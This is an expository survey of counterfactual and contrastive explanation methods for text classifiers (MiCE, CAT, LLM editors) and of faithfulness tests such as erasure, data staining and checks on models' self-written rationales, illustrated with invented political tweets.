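Highlighting parts of a post can't show what is missing from it. *Explanations based on the Missing* (2018) proposes a method that can, using a distinction from medicine. A pertinent positive is a factor whose presence is minimally sufficient for the classification, and a pertinent negative is one whose absence is necessary for it. In the paper's medical example, sputum and chills are pertinent negatives because the diagnosis depends on the patient not having them.

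The foil-tree rule "Red rather than Blue because it does not appeal to fairness" uses a pertinent negative. An editor can find one for a text by inserting words. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that computing a pertinent negative is equivalent to computing a counterfactual.

It is hard to explain a label by the words a tweet lacks, because a tweet lacks nearly every word in the language. Most missing words make no difference to the label, and a missing word that matters for one tweet may not matter for another. Many insertions could still flip the label, so the explanation depends heavily on which ones the program tries.

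### MiCE: training a model to make the edits

Ross, Marasović and Peters (2021), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, train the language model T5 to edit texts for a particular classifier. Their method has two stages.

In the first stage, T5 learns which words go with which label. A program uses gradients to find the words in each of the classifier's training texts that most affect the label's logit. It hides these words, which make up between 20% and 55% of the text, puts the label in front, and trains T5 to restore them. For the gun-law tweet, the program might give T5 "Red" followed by "Folks, another gun law" and a gap, and train it to fill the gap with "won't stop criminals".

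In the second stage, the program hides important words again but puts the foil's label in front of the text. T5 now receives "Blue" and the same gap, and may write "will save lives". The program uses a binary search to choose how much to hide. If hiding a quarter of the words flips the label, it tries hiding less; if not, it tries hiding more. It tests four amounts, with 15 versions of the text for each. If no version flips the label, it keeps the three with the highest probability of the foil and edits those again, for up to three rounds.

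Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on three RoBERTa classifiers, always using the second most likely label as the foil.

| Task | Texts | Flip rate | Share of words changed | Fluency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 5,000 | 100% | 17% | 0.98 |
| Newsgroup posts, six topics | 7,307 | 99% | 26% | 0.97 |
| Multiple-choice reading questions | 4,934 | 92% | 33% | 0.98 |

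Edits of these sizes would change about four to seven words in a 22-word tweet. The flip rate is less impressive than the small size of the edits, because a program that tries enough edits will nearly always find one that flips the prediction. Training the editor, the first stage, mainly makes the edits smaller. When Ross and colleagues skipped it, MiCE still flipped 99.5% of the film reviews, but it changed 36% of the words instead of 17%.

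MiCE also exposed shortcuts well. It flipped the prediction for one enthusiastic review from positive to negative by changing the "7/10" at the end to "4/10" and leaving all the praise in place. To see whether this was a pattern, Ross and colleagues took 902 reviews that MiCE had flipped with very small edits and compared how often it removed or inserted each word with how often the word appeared in the reviews. Low ratings such as "4/10" were among the words it removed unusually often to make a review positive, and "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10" were among those it removed to make one negative. The same count over many tweets could show whether "Folks" affects the classifier's predictions beyond a single tweet. For example, "Folks" might make up 0.1% of the words in the tweets but 2% of the removals, a ratio of 20.

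Despite its name, MiCE doesn't guarantee a minimal edit. It might change four words when two of them would have been enough. For a tweet, this is easy to check by undoing parts of the edit, since an edit with four changes has only 14 smaller combinations to test.

*Counterfactuals of Counterfactuals* (Filandrianos, Dervakos and colleagues, 2023) suggests another check for editors in general, since there is no agreed correct edit to compare their output with. The check is to feed the edited text back to the editor. Suppose the editor makes two changes to a tweet to switch the prediction from Red to Blue, then five to switch it back. Undoing the first two changes would have been enough, so the editor missed a smaller edit the second time.

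### Naming the attribute that an edit changes

An edit shows which words changed, but the reader has to work out what those words have in common. *Let the CAT out of the bag* (Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues, 2021) describes CAT, a method that also names the attributes the edit added or removed. CAT scores text on 42 attributes, such as politics, money and medicine, using classifiers trained on news categories or newsgroup topics.

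CAT hides or inserts words near the important parts of a text and has BERT, another language model, fill the gaps. It then ranks the results with a score of this form:

score = A − βK + λC + ηF − νD

A is the largest change in any attribute, and K is the number of attributes that changed noticeably, so CAT tends to select edits that change one or two attributes a lot. C rises with the score of a different class, F is the fluency, and D is the number of word changes. The Greek letters are weights that the developers choose.

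For example, a classifier put the headline "Pace of U.S. Factory Growth Climbs in Dec" under business. CAT replaced "Factory" with "population", which changed the prediction to science and technology. CAT reported an increase in the politics attribute and decreases in money and travel. Some of its other explanations are harder to understand. Inserting "virtual" before "settlements" in a headline about Israel changed the prediction from world news to science and technology, and the attributes that increased were arts and cryptography.

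CAT flipped the label of every text in tests on four datasets. On news headlines, it changed an average of 19% of the words, compared with 42% for MiCE. But this comparison favors CAT when there are more than two classes, because CAT can move a text to whichever other class is easiest to reach, while MiCE has to reach a chosen one. In two user studies with 75 participants in total, people guessed the classifier's label more accurately with CAT than with MiCE or an older method. They also rated CAT's explanations higher than those of a version without attributes.

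An attribute classifier for appeals to fairness, trained on hand-coded tweets like TribalGram's, would make CAT suitable for political posts. A user could then see an edit that changes the tweet's predicted group to Blue, with the note "adds an appeal to fairness". But the note would come from a separate model, as TribalGram's highlights do. Even if the edit does add an appeal to fairness, the group classifier may be responding only to the word "fair". One could test this by writing other edits that appeal to fairness in different words and checking whether they also flip the label.

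### Language models as editors

Newer methods mostly ask a large language model to write the edit. In *iFlip* (2026), Wang, Wang and Feldhus give the model several attempts. The model edits the text, and a separate classifier labels the result. If the label hasn't changed to the foil, the model tries again with feedback, which can be the classifier's confidence, a list of important words or a written critique. The process stops once the label changes to the foil, because further edits can undo the change.

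With Llama 3.3 70B as the editor, three earlier methods changed the news topic predicted by a BERT classifier for 42% to 64% of the texts. iFlip changed it for 90% with written critiques and 97.5% with all three kinds of feedback. iFlip's edits tended to be less similar to the original texts, though. On a 0-to-1 scale, average similarity was 0.53 with critiques and 0.46 with all the feedback, compared with 0.46 to 0.71 for the earlier methods.

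*A practical method for generating string counterfactuals* (2025) instead starts with a change to the model's internal representation and converts it into a change to the text. Jacovi and colleagues made such a change when they deleted gender information from the encoded biographies, and a method like this could show how deleting that information would change the text.

#### When the model explains its own label

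If the language model is also the classifier, a user can ask it which edits to the post would have changed its answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether the edits that models suggest are correct. They used tables of numbers and categories instead of posts, because nobody can check every possible edit to free text to find the smallest.

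One task gave the model a person's age and education and asked whether they earned more than $50,000. The others concerned house prices and heart disease. Each dataset contained every combination of the allowed values, roughly 1,600 to 1,920 cases, and the researchers had the model label all of them so they knew the nearest case with the other label. They used Gower distance, as TribalGram does, and defined excess distance as how much further an edit went than that nearest case.

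The seven models were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two DeepSeek-R1 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. Each model first revised the case so that its answer would change, with no limit on the size of the edit. In a separate run, it had to make the smallest revision that would change its answer. The table gives averages over the seven models, with the excess distance calculated only for edits that flipped the label.

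| Task | Flip rate, any edit | Excess distance | Flip rate, smallest edit | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

Without a limit, the models overshot by 0.36, more than a third of the greatest possible distance between two cases. When o3 had to turn a cheap house into an expensive one, it picked the largest house in the dataset, with the most rooms and floors, 46% of the time. This is like explaining the gun-law tweet's label by replacing the tweet with a speech at a gun-control rally. When the models had to make the smallest edit that would flip the label, most of their edits didn't flip it, and they found the smallest edit only 15% of the time on average.

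Mayne and colleagues ruled out some simple reasons for the failures. They reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91% of its failed edits still failed under every wording, so an unstable boundary wasn't the main problem. The reasoning models picked the closest of four cases at least 98% of the time, so arithmetic wasn't their main problem either. In 30 samples of its reasoning, one of the DeepSeek models never tried to predict its own answer to the edited case, and often wrote as if some other model would label it. Explicitly telling it to predict its own answers raised its flip rate only from 21% to 23%.

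The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones may do better, although Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its results. Results on real text look better. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten Llama and Qwen models label film reviews and pairs of sentences, then edit each text as little as possible to change their own label. On the reviews, the average flip rate rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest, and from 12% to 87% for Qwen. Across all the tests, the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

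These results contradict each other less than they seem to. A film review has obvious words to reverse, such as "dull", but a table doesn't show the age at which a model's income prediction changes. Kalyvas and colleagues could measure how close an edit stayed to the original, but not whether a smaller edit would have worked. In a sample exchange from their prompts, the model turns "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" into "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". This edit reverses everything the sentence says about the film, so it doesn't show which part the label depended on.

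They also tried having the model list the words behind its label before editing them. For the largest Qwen model, this made the edits to film reviews closer to the originals and more focused on passages that people had marked as evidence. But the flip rate fell from 94% to 83%, so the edits looked more reasonable and worked less often. Anyone who asks a language model for a Blue version of a Red tweet should therefore have the model label the new version in a fresh session. (Reasons that a model states in words, without an edit, need different tests.)

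### Three ways to flip one tweet

Here is another invented tweet:

> Good crowd at the school budget meeting. Thank you Senator Hale for answering every question. #SmallTownStrong

Suppose a simple classifier calculates Red's lead over Blue by adding up a contribution from each word. "Hale", the name of a conservative senator, adds 0.7, and the hashtag adds 0.6. "Budget" adds nothing, and the remaining words together subtract 0.4, so Red leads by 0.9. Moore is a liberal senator.

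| Edit | Red's lead | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | Red |
| Delete "Hale" | 0.2 | Red |
| Replace "Hale" with "Moore" (−0.7) | −0.5 | Blue |
| Replace the hashtag with #HealthyPlanet (−0.6) | −0.3 | Blue |
| Replace "budget" with "climate" (−1.0) | −0.1 | Blue |

Replacing "Hale" with "Moore" changes the label, even though thanking a senator for answering questions is neither conservative nor liberal. A user who had assumed that the classifier detected the writer's values would see that this was wrong. Deleting one word at a time would not have revealed this, because the tweet is still labeled Red without "Hale".

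The climate edit, by contrast, changes the prediction only because "climate" is strong evidence for Blue, and "budget" contributed nothing to the Red prediction. The edit shows something the tweet lacks, but it does not show that the tweet was classified as Red because it mentioned a budget. Erasure distinguishes the two cases because it gives "Hale" a score of 0.7 and "budget" a score of zero.

This shows little about how liberals and conservatives differ. People tend to thank the senator who came to their town, so whom they thank depends partly on where they live. If researchers labeled the training tweets by the accounts each user follows, as Ahn and colleagues did, followers of Senator Hale were also more likely to be labeled Red. The classifier may then have learned little more than who follows whom. To learn how the two groups talk about schools, researchers would need to compare many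 of their posts about schools instead of editing one.

A second classifier with the same accuracy might not change its prediction after the swap. According to *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of research on equally good models, counterfactuals for one such model often fail on another. *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020) found that counterfactuals are more likely to fail this way when the method looks for the smallest change than when it stays close to real data, though staying close to real data requires larger changes. So although the smallest edit describes one classifier's boundary well, it is a poor guide to anything else.

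#### Choosing which edit to show

The three edits that turn the tweet Blue each replace one word, and they have nothing else in common. Different edits can also have the same effect on real texts. Ross and colleagues compared MiCE with people who had edited the same 76 film reviews. Both sets of edits flipped the classifier's label and were about the same size, but on average MiCE changed only 30% of the words that the people had changed. In an example from *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026), removing any one of five words, including "the" and "is", from a nine-word prompt lowered the score of the language model's output from 9 out of 100 to 0 or 1.

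Whoever runs the classifier can take advantage of this. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), Hinns, Goethals and colleagues imagine a bank that denies a woman a loan and tells her that she would have needed a higher income and two more years of work. The bank doesn't tell her that being a man would also have been enough, even though it claims to prefer explanations that change the fewest features. Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if it isn't ranked first under the rule the provider really uses.

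But a provider can also choose the rule for ranking explanations after seeing the results. In another of Hinns and colleagues' loan examples, an explanation that involves gender ranks first if the rule counts changed features, but one that leaves gender unchanged ranks first if the rule measures the total size of the changes. Both rules are defensible. They found that even an auditor with full access to the procedure would have trouble detecting such a choice, so they recommend standard, reproducible procedures over trying to catch cherry-picking afterward.

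An operator who wanted the classifier to look sensible could show the climate edit to the senator tweet and leave out the name edit. Counting the changed words wouldn't expose this, because all three edits change the same number. Reporting the selection rule, as with foil trees, would help only if the operator fixed the rule before seeing the edits and showed every edit that tied for first.

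## Testing whether a rationale matches the classifier

Anyone who can run the classifier can check an edit by entering the edited post and seeing whether the label changes. Highlighted words, rules and written reasons cannot be checked this directly. Most tests of these rationales change the post in some way and compare the classifier's response with the response expected if the rationale were right.

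### Deleting the rationale, or keeping nothing else

The best-known tests are for highlighted words. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two measures for a collection of seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted group's probability when a program removes the rationale from the post. Sufficiency is the drop when the program removes everything else:

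comprehensiveness = p(fact | whole post) − p(fact | post without the rationale)

sufficiency = p(fact | whole post) − p(fact | rationale alone)

Suppose a classifier gives the gun-law tweet a probability of 0.80 for Red, and a program highlights "Lock up the ones breaking". The probability is 0.55 without those five words and 0.74 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25, and sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.74 = 0.06.

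The names are a little confusing, because a faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness but low sufficiency. Negative comprehensiveness would mean that removing the words that supposedly led to the prediction made the classifier more confident in it.

A program could get a perfect sufficiency of zero by highlighting the whole tweet, so it only makes sense to compare rationales of about the same length. If a method scores every word instead of choosing a few, DeYoung and colleagues take as many of the top-scoring words as people marked on average in that dataset. They also average the results over five cutoffs, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%.

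### Asking about the named foil

Neither measure mentions a foil. When Red's probability falls from 0.80 to 0.55, the missing 0.25 has to go to other groups, and comprehensiveness is the same whichever groups those are. Here is one way the numbers could look with three groups:

| | Red | Libertarian | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole post | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Without the rationale | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
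| Rationale alone | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

Replacing the fact's probability with the pairwise probability, p(fact) / (p(fact) + p(foil)), makes the comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests contrastive. The contrastive version of comprehensiveness is the δ that Jacovi and colleagues use to rank words.

| Question | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Why Red? | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Why Red rather than Libertarian? | 0.26 | −0.08 |
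| Why Red rather than Blue? | 0.02 | 0.15 |

"Lock up the ones breaking" is a good rationale for Red rather than Libertarian. These five words alone favor Red over Libertarian more strongly than the whole tweet does, because libertarians share the objection to gun laws in the rest of the tweet. But the same words are a poor rationale for Red rather than Blue, which can't be seen from the ordinary scores of 0.25 and 0.06.

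The values 0.26 and 0.02 differ partly because Red's lead over Blue was wider to begin with. Deleting the rationale reduces Red's lead over Libertarian by 1.36 logits and its lead over Blue by 0.37 logits, so the deletion still affects the Libertarian comparison more, but the difference is less extreme.

### Text unlike anything in training

The main objection to these tests is that they give the classifier a kind of text it never saw in training, so its training did not determine how it should respond. Without the rationale, the gun-law tweet reads "Folks, another gun law won't stop criminals. the laws we already have and leave law-abiding owners alone." Red's probability may have dropped because the tweet lost its evidence for Red, or because its second sentence is now ungrammatical.

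Jacovi and colleagues' use of mask tokens partly addresses the problem of unfamiliar input, since RoBERTa was pretrained on text containing them. But developers usually fine-tune such a model on complete texts, so it may not have learned to classify masked posts. They can fix this by also masking random words in the labeled posts during fine-tuning. The tests apply to the classifier in use only if developers do this before deployment, because fine-tuning it again afterward produces a new classifier.

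DeYoung and colleagues compare each result with the average over ten random rankings of the words. Random deletion also produces broken text, so the difference between the two results is better evidence than either alone. If deleting five random words from the gun-law tweet lowers Red's probability by 0.20, a drop of 0.25 for the highlighted words is unimpressive. This table shows their results for a BERT-based classifier of film reviews. The last column shows how well each ranking matches the passages that people marked.

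| How the words were ranked | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Match with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

All three methods beat random ranking on both tests. LIME did best on both but was hardly better than chance at picking the passages people had marked, while attention matched those passages best. Judging the methods by plausibility would therefore have put them in nearly the wrong order.

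LIME has an advantage on this test because it also scores words by deleting some of them and observing the output. Any method built on deletion will tend to do well on a deletion test, even if the classifier's response to deletions is poor evidence of how it handles ordinary posts. The random baseline doesn't remove this problem, and it isn't quite a fair comparison, because removing a whole phrase disrupts a sentence differently from removing five scattered words.

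Another option is to delete the words from all the training posts as well and retrain the classifier, as Sara Hooker and colleagues did with images in a procedure called ROAR. The new classifier is then tested on the same kind of shortened posts it was trained on. But a drop in its accuracy shows only that the deleted words carried information that was hard to replace, not that the original classifier used it.

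### Measures that disagree

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also contradict each other. Suppose the classifier needs only one objection to gun laws to be confident of Red, and the tweet contains two. Rationale A highlights one of these objections, and rationale B highlights some weaker evidence that appears only once:

| | Red without the rationale | Red with only the rationale | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
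|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale A | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Rationale B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness rank the two rationales differently, and both results are correct. A is more faithful by sufficiency because it is enough on its own to produce the label, while B is more faithful by comprehensiveness because the classifier loses more confidence without it.

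*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that such reversals are possible between any two of three common measures. The third is infidelity, which tests the sizes of the word scores. If a method gives "Folks" a score of 0.20 and "criminals" a score of 0.10, deleting both should lower the output by 0.30. If the output actually falls by 0.25, the squared error is 0.0025. Infidelity is the average of such errors over many random changes to the input. A method could rank all the words correctly and still do badly on infidelity because its scores are too large.

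Shanklin and colleagues think "faithful" leaves several things open, such as what exactly a rationale claims about the model and which altered inputs are relevant to that claim, so one of these measures doesn't have to be the correct one. Whoever runs the test has to settle these questions and defend the answers. They apply this view to the notices in which American law requires lenders to give rejected loan applicants the principal reasons for the decision. The legal setting justifies some of the choices in one bank's proposed procedure but leaves others open. When an explanation is contrastive, the question it answers settles one choice. The score has to take the foil into account, because otherwise it tests a claim that the rationale didn't make.

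Faithfulness measures disagree in practice as well as in theory. *DocXEval* (2026) compared how several of them rank explanation methods for models that read documents with both text and images. One measure correlated with others at about 0.5 to 0.65, while two did not correlate with the rest. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites earlier work by Richard Tomsett and colleagues in which the method that one measure ranked highest was often ranked lowest by another. It recommends using several measures and reporting where they disagree.

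The choice between sufficiency and comprehensiveness can affect the conclusion, as a study of legal texts shows. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, trained a model to predict which human rights articles a court case involves. To reduce stereotypes, they added a training term that pushed apart the model's representations of words with opposite meanings related to warmth and competence. With the top 5% of tokens kept, average sufficiency worsened from 0.128 to 0.170, with a decline in all five training runs. Comprehensiveness hardly changed, so measuring it alone would have suggested that the new training had no effect on the explanations. Pairing the same words at random worsened sufficiency by a similar amount, so the effect was not specific to stereotypes. The model's predictions also didn't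 become fairer between groups of applicants.

For the original model, sufficiency was 0.129 with 1% of the tokens kept and 0.128 with 10% kept, though one would expect ten times as much evidence to bring the prediction noticeably closer to the original. For the modified model, keeping more tokens made sufficiency worse, from 0.160 to 0.180. These results may arise because, with 90% to 99% of the text masked, much of the score reflects how the model reacts to the masks. El Kacemi and colleagues suggest repeating the test without masking.

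### Planting a word to be found

Erasure can compare candidate rationales, but nobody knows the right rationale for a real prediction. Jacovi and colleagues addressed this by planting a known rationale in the training data, a technique called "data staining" that Jacob Sippy, Gagan Bansal and Daniel Weld had proposed in 2020.

Jacovi and colleagues used language inference, the task from their test of shared words, where the labels are "follows", "contradicts" and "neither". In one version of the data, they began the second sentence of each pair with "Indeed," if it followed from the first and with "Though," if it did not. "Though" separates "contradicts" from "follows" but does not separate "contradicts" from "neither". They trained a new classifier on this data, masking the planted word in 10% of the examples so that masking it later would not produce unfamiliar text. They trained two more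 classifiers on versions that each singled out a different label. All three were more than 97% accurate on similarly altered test data, compared with 90% for their ordinary classifier on unaltered text, so they had evidently learned to use the planted words.

A good contrastive method should rank the planted word first when the singled-out label is the fact or the foil, and some other word first when it is neither. On random samples of 1,000 examples, the tested method did this 98.5%, 96.9% and 96.1% of the time. The pairwise probability also identified the right foil. When the first classifier predicted "neither", masking the planted word lowered the pairwise probability by an average of 0.101 against "follows" but only 0.002 against "contradicts".

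The same check would work for tweets. One could put "Indeed," at the start of every Blue tweet and "Though," at the start of every Red or Libertarian one, then retrain the classifier. The top word should be "Though" for "why Red rather than Blue?" and something else for "why Red rather than Libertarian?". Attention highlights are the same for both questions, so they will be wrong for one of them.

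This is the only test here with a known right answer, but it is an easy one. The planted word always appears in the same place and perfectly predicts one label, while the evidence in a real tweet is usually weaker and spread over several phrases. A harder version could add "Folks" to the middle of 70% of the Red tweets and 30% of the others. The classifier might then learn to use the word only sometimes, so a method that missed it could still be right about a particular tweet. Planting a word also requires retraining, so the check tests the explanation method rather than any rationale for the original classifier. A method that fails is probably not worth using, but one that passes could still be wrong about the gun-law tweet.

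### What a high fidelity leaves open

A rule from a surrogate tree can't be tested by erasure, especially a rule such as "because it does not appeal to fairness", which refers to something the tweet doesn't contain. These rules are usually supported by fidelity, which is weaker evidence than it seems.

Suppose the classifier labels a tweet Red if it opens with "Folks" and Blue if it doesn't. The tree can use only the scored attributes, including Fairness. In the sample of 100 nearby tweets, it happens that the ones that open with "Folks" are exactly the ones that don't appeal to fairness:

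| Opens with "Folks" | Appeals to fairness | Tweets in the sample | Classifier | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 50 | Red | Red |
| No | Yes | 50 | Blue | Blue |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | Red | Blue |
| No | No | 0 | Blue | Red |

The tree splits on Fairness and has a fidelity of 100%. But the classifier doesn't use fairness, and the tree and classifier would disagree about every tweet in the bottom two rows. Testing the tree on new tweets from the same source wouldn't reveal the mismatch, because those tweets would have the same pattern.

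The attributes don't have to be perfectly matched for this to happen. If four of the 100 tweets were in the bottom two rows, fidelity would still be 96%, even though the tree would be wrong about all four of the tweets that could show which attribute the classifier uses. Fidelity on those tweets alone would be more informative, though there may be too few of them to measure it well.

If the tree could use both attributes and they always occurred together, nothing in the data would favor the right one, and a new sample might lead the tree to choose the other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result about feature rankings. When features are correlated and equally good models can rank them differently, no method can be faithful to each model, give a stable ranking across models and avoid ties. Averaging over many models makes the ranking stable, but interchangeable features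 then tie. This suggests training several trees on different samples. If half split on Fairness and half on "Folks", an accurate report would name both.

Only an intervention can show whether the classifier uses the word "Folks" or the lack of an appeal to fairness. One test is to add such an appeal to the gun-law tweet, keep "Folks" and run the classifier again. If the label stays Red under several wordings of the appeal, the tree's rule is wrong, even if its fidelity is high.

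### Reasons written by the classifying model

A language model that labels a post can also write a sentence explaining its choice. Researchers test the claims in this explanation because it isn't part of the post, so they can't delete it from the post.

#### Adding a reason to the input

Pepa Atanasova and colleagues published an early test of this kind in 2023. A separate editing model inserts words that change the prediction into the input, and the researchers check whether the new explanation mentions them. For example, suppose inserting "Folks" into a tweet changes its label from Blue to Red. If the new explanation is only that the tweet defends gun owners, it omits the word that changed the label.

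In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) point out that the inserted word may not be the only cause of the change, because the model may base its new prediction on another part of the text. The test is also easy to pass for the wrong reason, since an explanation that quoted the entire tweet would always mention the inserted word.

#### Supplying what the model says is missing

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested explicitly contrastive reasons. Language models answered questions by choosing among several candidates, each described in a short profile, and then stated which candidate they had ruled out and what its profile lacked. When asked which film's director died later, Llama 3.1 8B chose one film and wrote that it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile did not mention the director's death.

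The model's stated reason was that the film's profile didn't mention the director's death. If that was really the reason, adding a mention might change the model's choice, whether or not it was true. Rastogi added a sentence to the profile saying that the director died in 2010. When asked again, the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall*.

But any added sentence might have drawn the model's attention to that film. Rastogi therefore asked each question again under five conditions:

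- with nothing changed, to confirm that the model repeats its answer
- with the missing fact added to the rejected candidate's profile
- with an irrelevant sentence of similar length added there instead
- with the missing fact added to a third candidate that the model hadn't mentioned and whose profile also lacked it
- with the irrelevant sentence added to that third candidate

The third candidate matters because a model that relies on a date of death should rely on it in any profile. Rastogi designed the study mainly to detect an effect in that candidate.

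An odds ratio summarizes each comparison. In the first part of the study, only the missing fact drew the model to the rejected candidate on 25 questions, and only the irrelevant sentence did on seven, so the odds ratio is 25/7 = 3.57. The table gives the results for all three parts, with p-values corrected for the study's twelve comparisons.

| Part | Missing fact against irrelevant sentence, rejected candidate | The same, third candidate |
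|---|---|---|
| A: three models, four candidates | 3.57 (p = 0.02) | 2.83 (p = 0.24) |
| B: three other models, four candidates | 1.67 (p = 1.00) | 3.25 (p = 0.25) |
| C: the models from part A, six candidates | 2.13 (p = 0.15) | 4.40 (p = 0.02) |

All six odds ratios are above 1, which would be unlikely if the sentence's content made no difference. But only two are statistically significant after the correction, and they are for different candidates in different parts. Neither effect was significant with the new models in part B, though that part was too small to rule out an effect like the one in part A. The result in part C is also no longer significant if Mistral 7B is left out.

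The effect is also small in absolute terms. In part A, the sentence supplying the missing fact had an advantage over the irrelevant sentence of 18 questions out of about 380, or roughly 5%. For most questions, the model made the same choice with either sentence.

In the study's strongest result, from part C, the same irrelevant sentence, unrelated to the stated reasons, was more likely to attract the model when it was in the rejected candidate's profile than in the third candidate's (odds ratio 4.00, corrected p = 0.0008). Models may be easier to push toward their second choice, whatever is used to push them. Without the irrelevant sentence as a control, a reader could mistake this effect for evidence that the stated reason was faithful.

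The objection about unfamiliar text applies here too. A missing fact fits into a profile more naturally than a random sentence does. When Rastogi looked only at the one-third of questions where the two read about equally naturally, the odds ratio in part A fell to 2.00 and was no longer significant. The results also depended on reading the models' answers correctly. The first version of the program that did this sometimes recorded the rejected candidate as the chosen one, and it would have produced six significant results instead of four.

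The most useful finding may be that about 32% of the specific reasons cited the absence of something the profile contained. One can check explanations for tweets in a similar way without running the model again. If a tweet is said not to be Blue because it never mentions background checks, one can search the tweet for them.

The full experiment would be harder to adapt. Each of Rastogi's candidates had its own profile, but Red and Blue are possible labels for the same tweet, so any added sentence changes the evidence for both. Suppose the rationale is that the gun-law tweet isn't Blue because it doesn't appeal to fairness. Adding such an appeal might change the label to Blue because liberals write that way, even if the original decision had nothing to do with fairness. A better control than an irrelevant sentence would be an equally Blue sentence about something not in the rationale, such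 as the climate. If both sentences change the label equally often, the stated reason has no more effect than the unstated one.

#### Evidence for and against the label

A tweet usually contains some evidence for the foil, and an explanation that omits it makes a close decision look clear. In *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, Patil (2025) measured how often written reasons mention evidence on each side. The language model DeepSeek-R1 labeled and explained more than 100,000 texts. Patil trained simple word-based classifiers on the same tasks and used them to find up to five words in each text that counted most for the label and up to five that counted most against it. The table shows the average share of those words that appeared in the explanation when the simple classifier was logistic regression.

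| Task | For the label: model right | For the label: model wrong | Against the label: model right | Against the label: model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of entity | 52% | 30% | 12% | 21% |
| News topic | 53% | 47% | 15% | 25% |
| Film reviews | 28% | 21% | 13% | 20% |

Written reasons include some contrary evidence, but much less than supporting evidence. Patil emphasizes that they include more contrary evidence when the model is wrong, which could make such evidence a useful warning sign.

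That may be an artifact of how the method counts words. In Patil's detailed description, words count for or against the label that the simple classifier predicts, which may differ from the language model's label. Suppose the language model wrongly calls a film review negative because of the word "dull", while the simple classifier correctly calls it positive. "Dull" counts against the simple classifier's label, so the language model appears to cite contrary evidence when it is giving the reason for its own answer. Comparing both kinds of words with the language model's own label would show whether this mismatch is the cause.

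The words also come from another classifier, so citing them doesn't prove that they influenced the language model, as Patil acknowledges. Removing the supporting words from the news texts left the language model's accuracy almost unchanged at 84.8%, compared with 85.4% after removing random words. Removing the contrary words raised it to 87.7%. These words therefore had some effect on the language model, but apparently not a large one.

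#### Looking inside the model

Bhan and colleagues test written explanations against the model's internal computation. Another language model lists the concepts that an explanation mentions, such as "business" for a news story. The researchers find the direction in the network that represents each concept by subtracting the model's average internal state for texts without the concept from its average for texts with it. They then remove increasing amounts of that direction while the model processes the text and record how the probability of its label changes. An explanation's score is the share of its concepts whose removal lowers that probability.

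On news stories that the models labeled correctly, the average score was 55% for the smallest Gemma 2 model, 96% for the middle one and 74% for the largest. On legal provisions, all three scored between 53% and 59%. Many of the concepts in these explanations therefore had no measurable effect on the label, and larger models didn't reliably do better.

This method comes closer to the definition of faithfulness than checking whether an explanation names an inserted word. But it tests only the concepts the explanation mentions. A model could label a tweet Red mainly because of "Folks", give two other reasons that each had a slight effect, and score 100%. The method also requires a fixed list of concepts and many texts labeled for each one. For political tweets, hand-coded attributes like TribalGram's could serve as the list.

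#### Two tests of the same explanation

Tests of written explanations also give conflicting results. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) applied two measures to explanations by four language models on six tasks. One averages three tests, including whether the model detects that important words are missing from the input. The other checks whether the model switches to a different answer when shown the explanation rewritten to support that answer. The two measures conflicted on about half of the explanations.

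Some of that conflict comes from the cutoff Dhaini and colleagues chose. The first measure gives a score from 0 to 1, and they counted only the top quarter of scores as faithful. If 75% of the explanations count as faithful under the second measure, the two measures must disagree on at least half of them, even if they rank the explanations in the same order. Still, the result is a good reason not to rely on a single measure. The second measure also seems to test something different from faithfulness. A model that accepts any explanation it is shown would always pass, even if its own explanations had nothing to do with its first answer.

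### Tests on group prediction

None of these studies tested rationales for predictions of an author's politics. DeYoung and colleagues' datasets included film reviews, clinical trials, fact-checking and questions about texts. Jacovi and colleagues came closest by predicting people's occupations from short texts, but they planted words only in the language inference data. El Kacemi and colleagues compared groups of applicants, but their model predicted legal articles.

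The deletion and planted-word tests don't depend on what the labels mean, so anyone with TribalGram's tweets and network could run them. The useful test for its tree would be to reword a tweet so that one attribute changes, have people code the new version, and see whether the network's label changes as the tree's rule implies.

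## What a short social-media post can support

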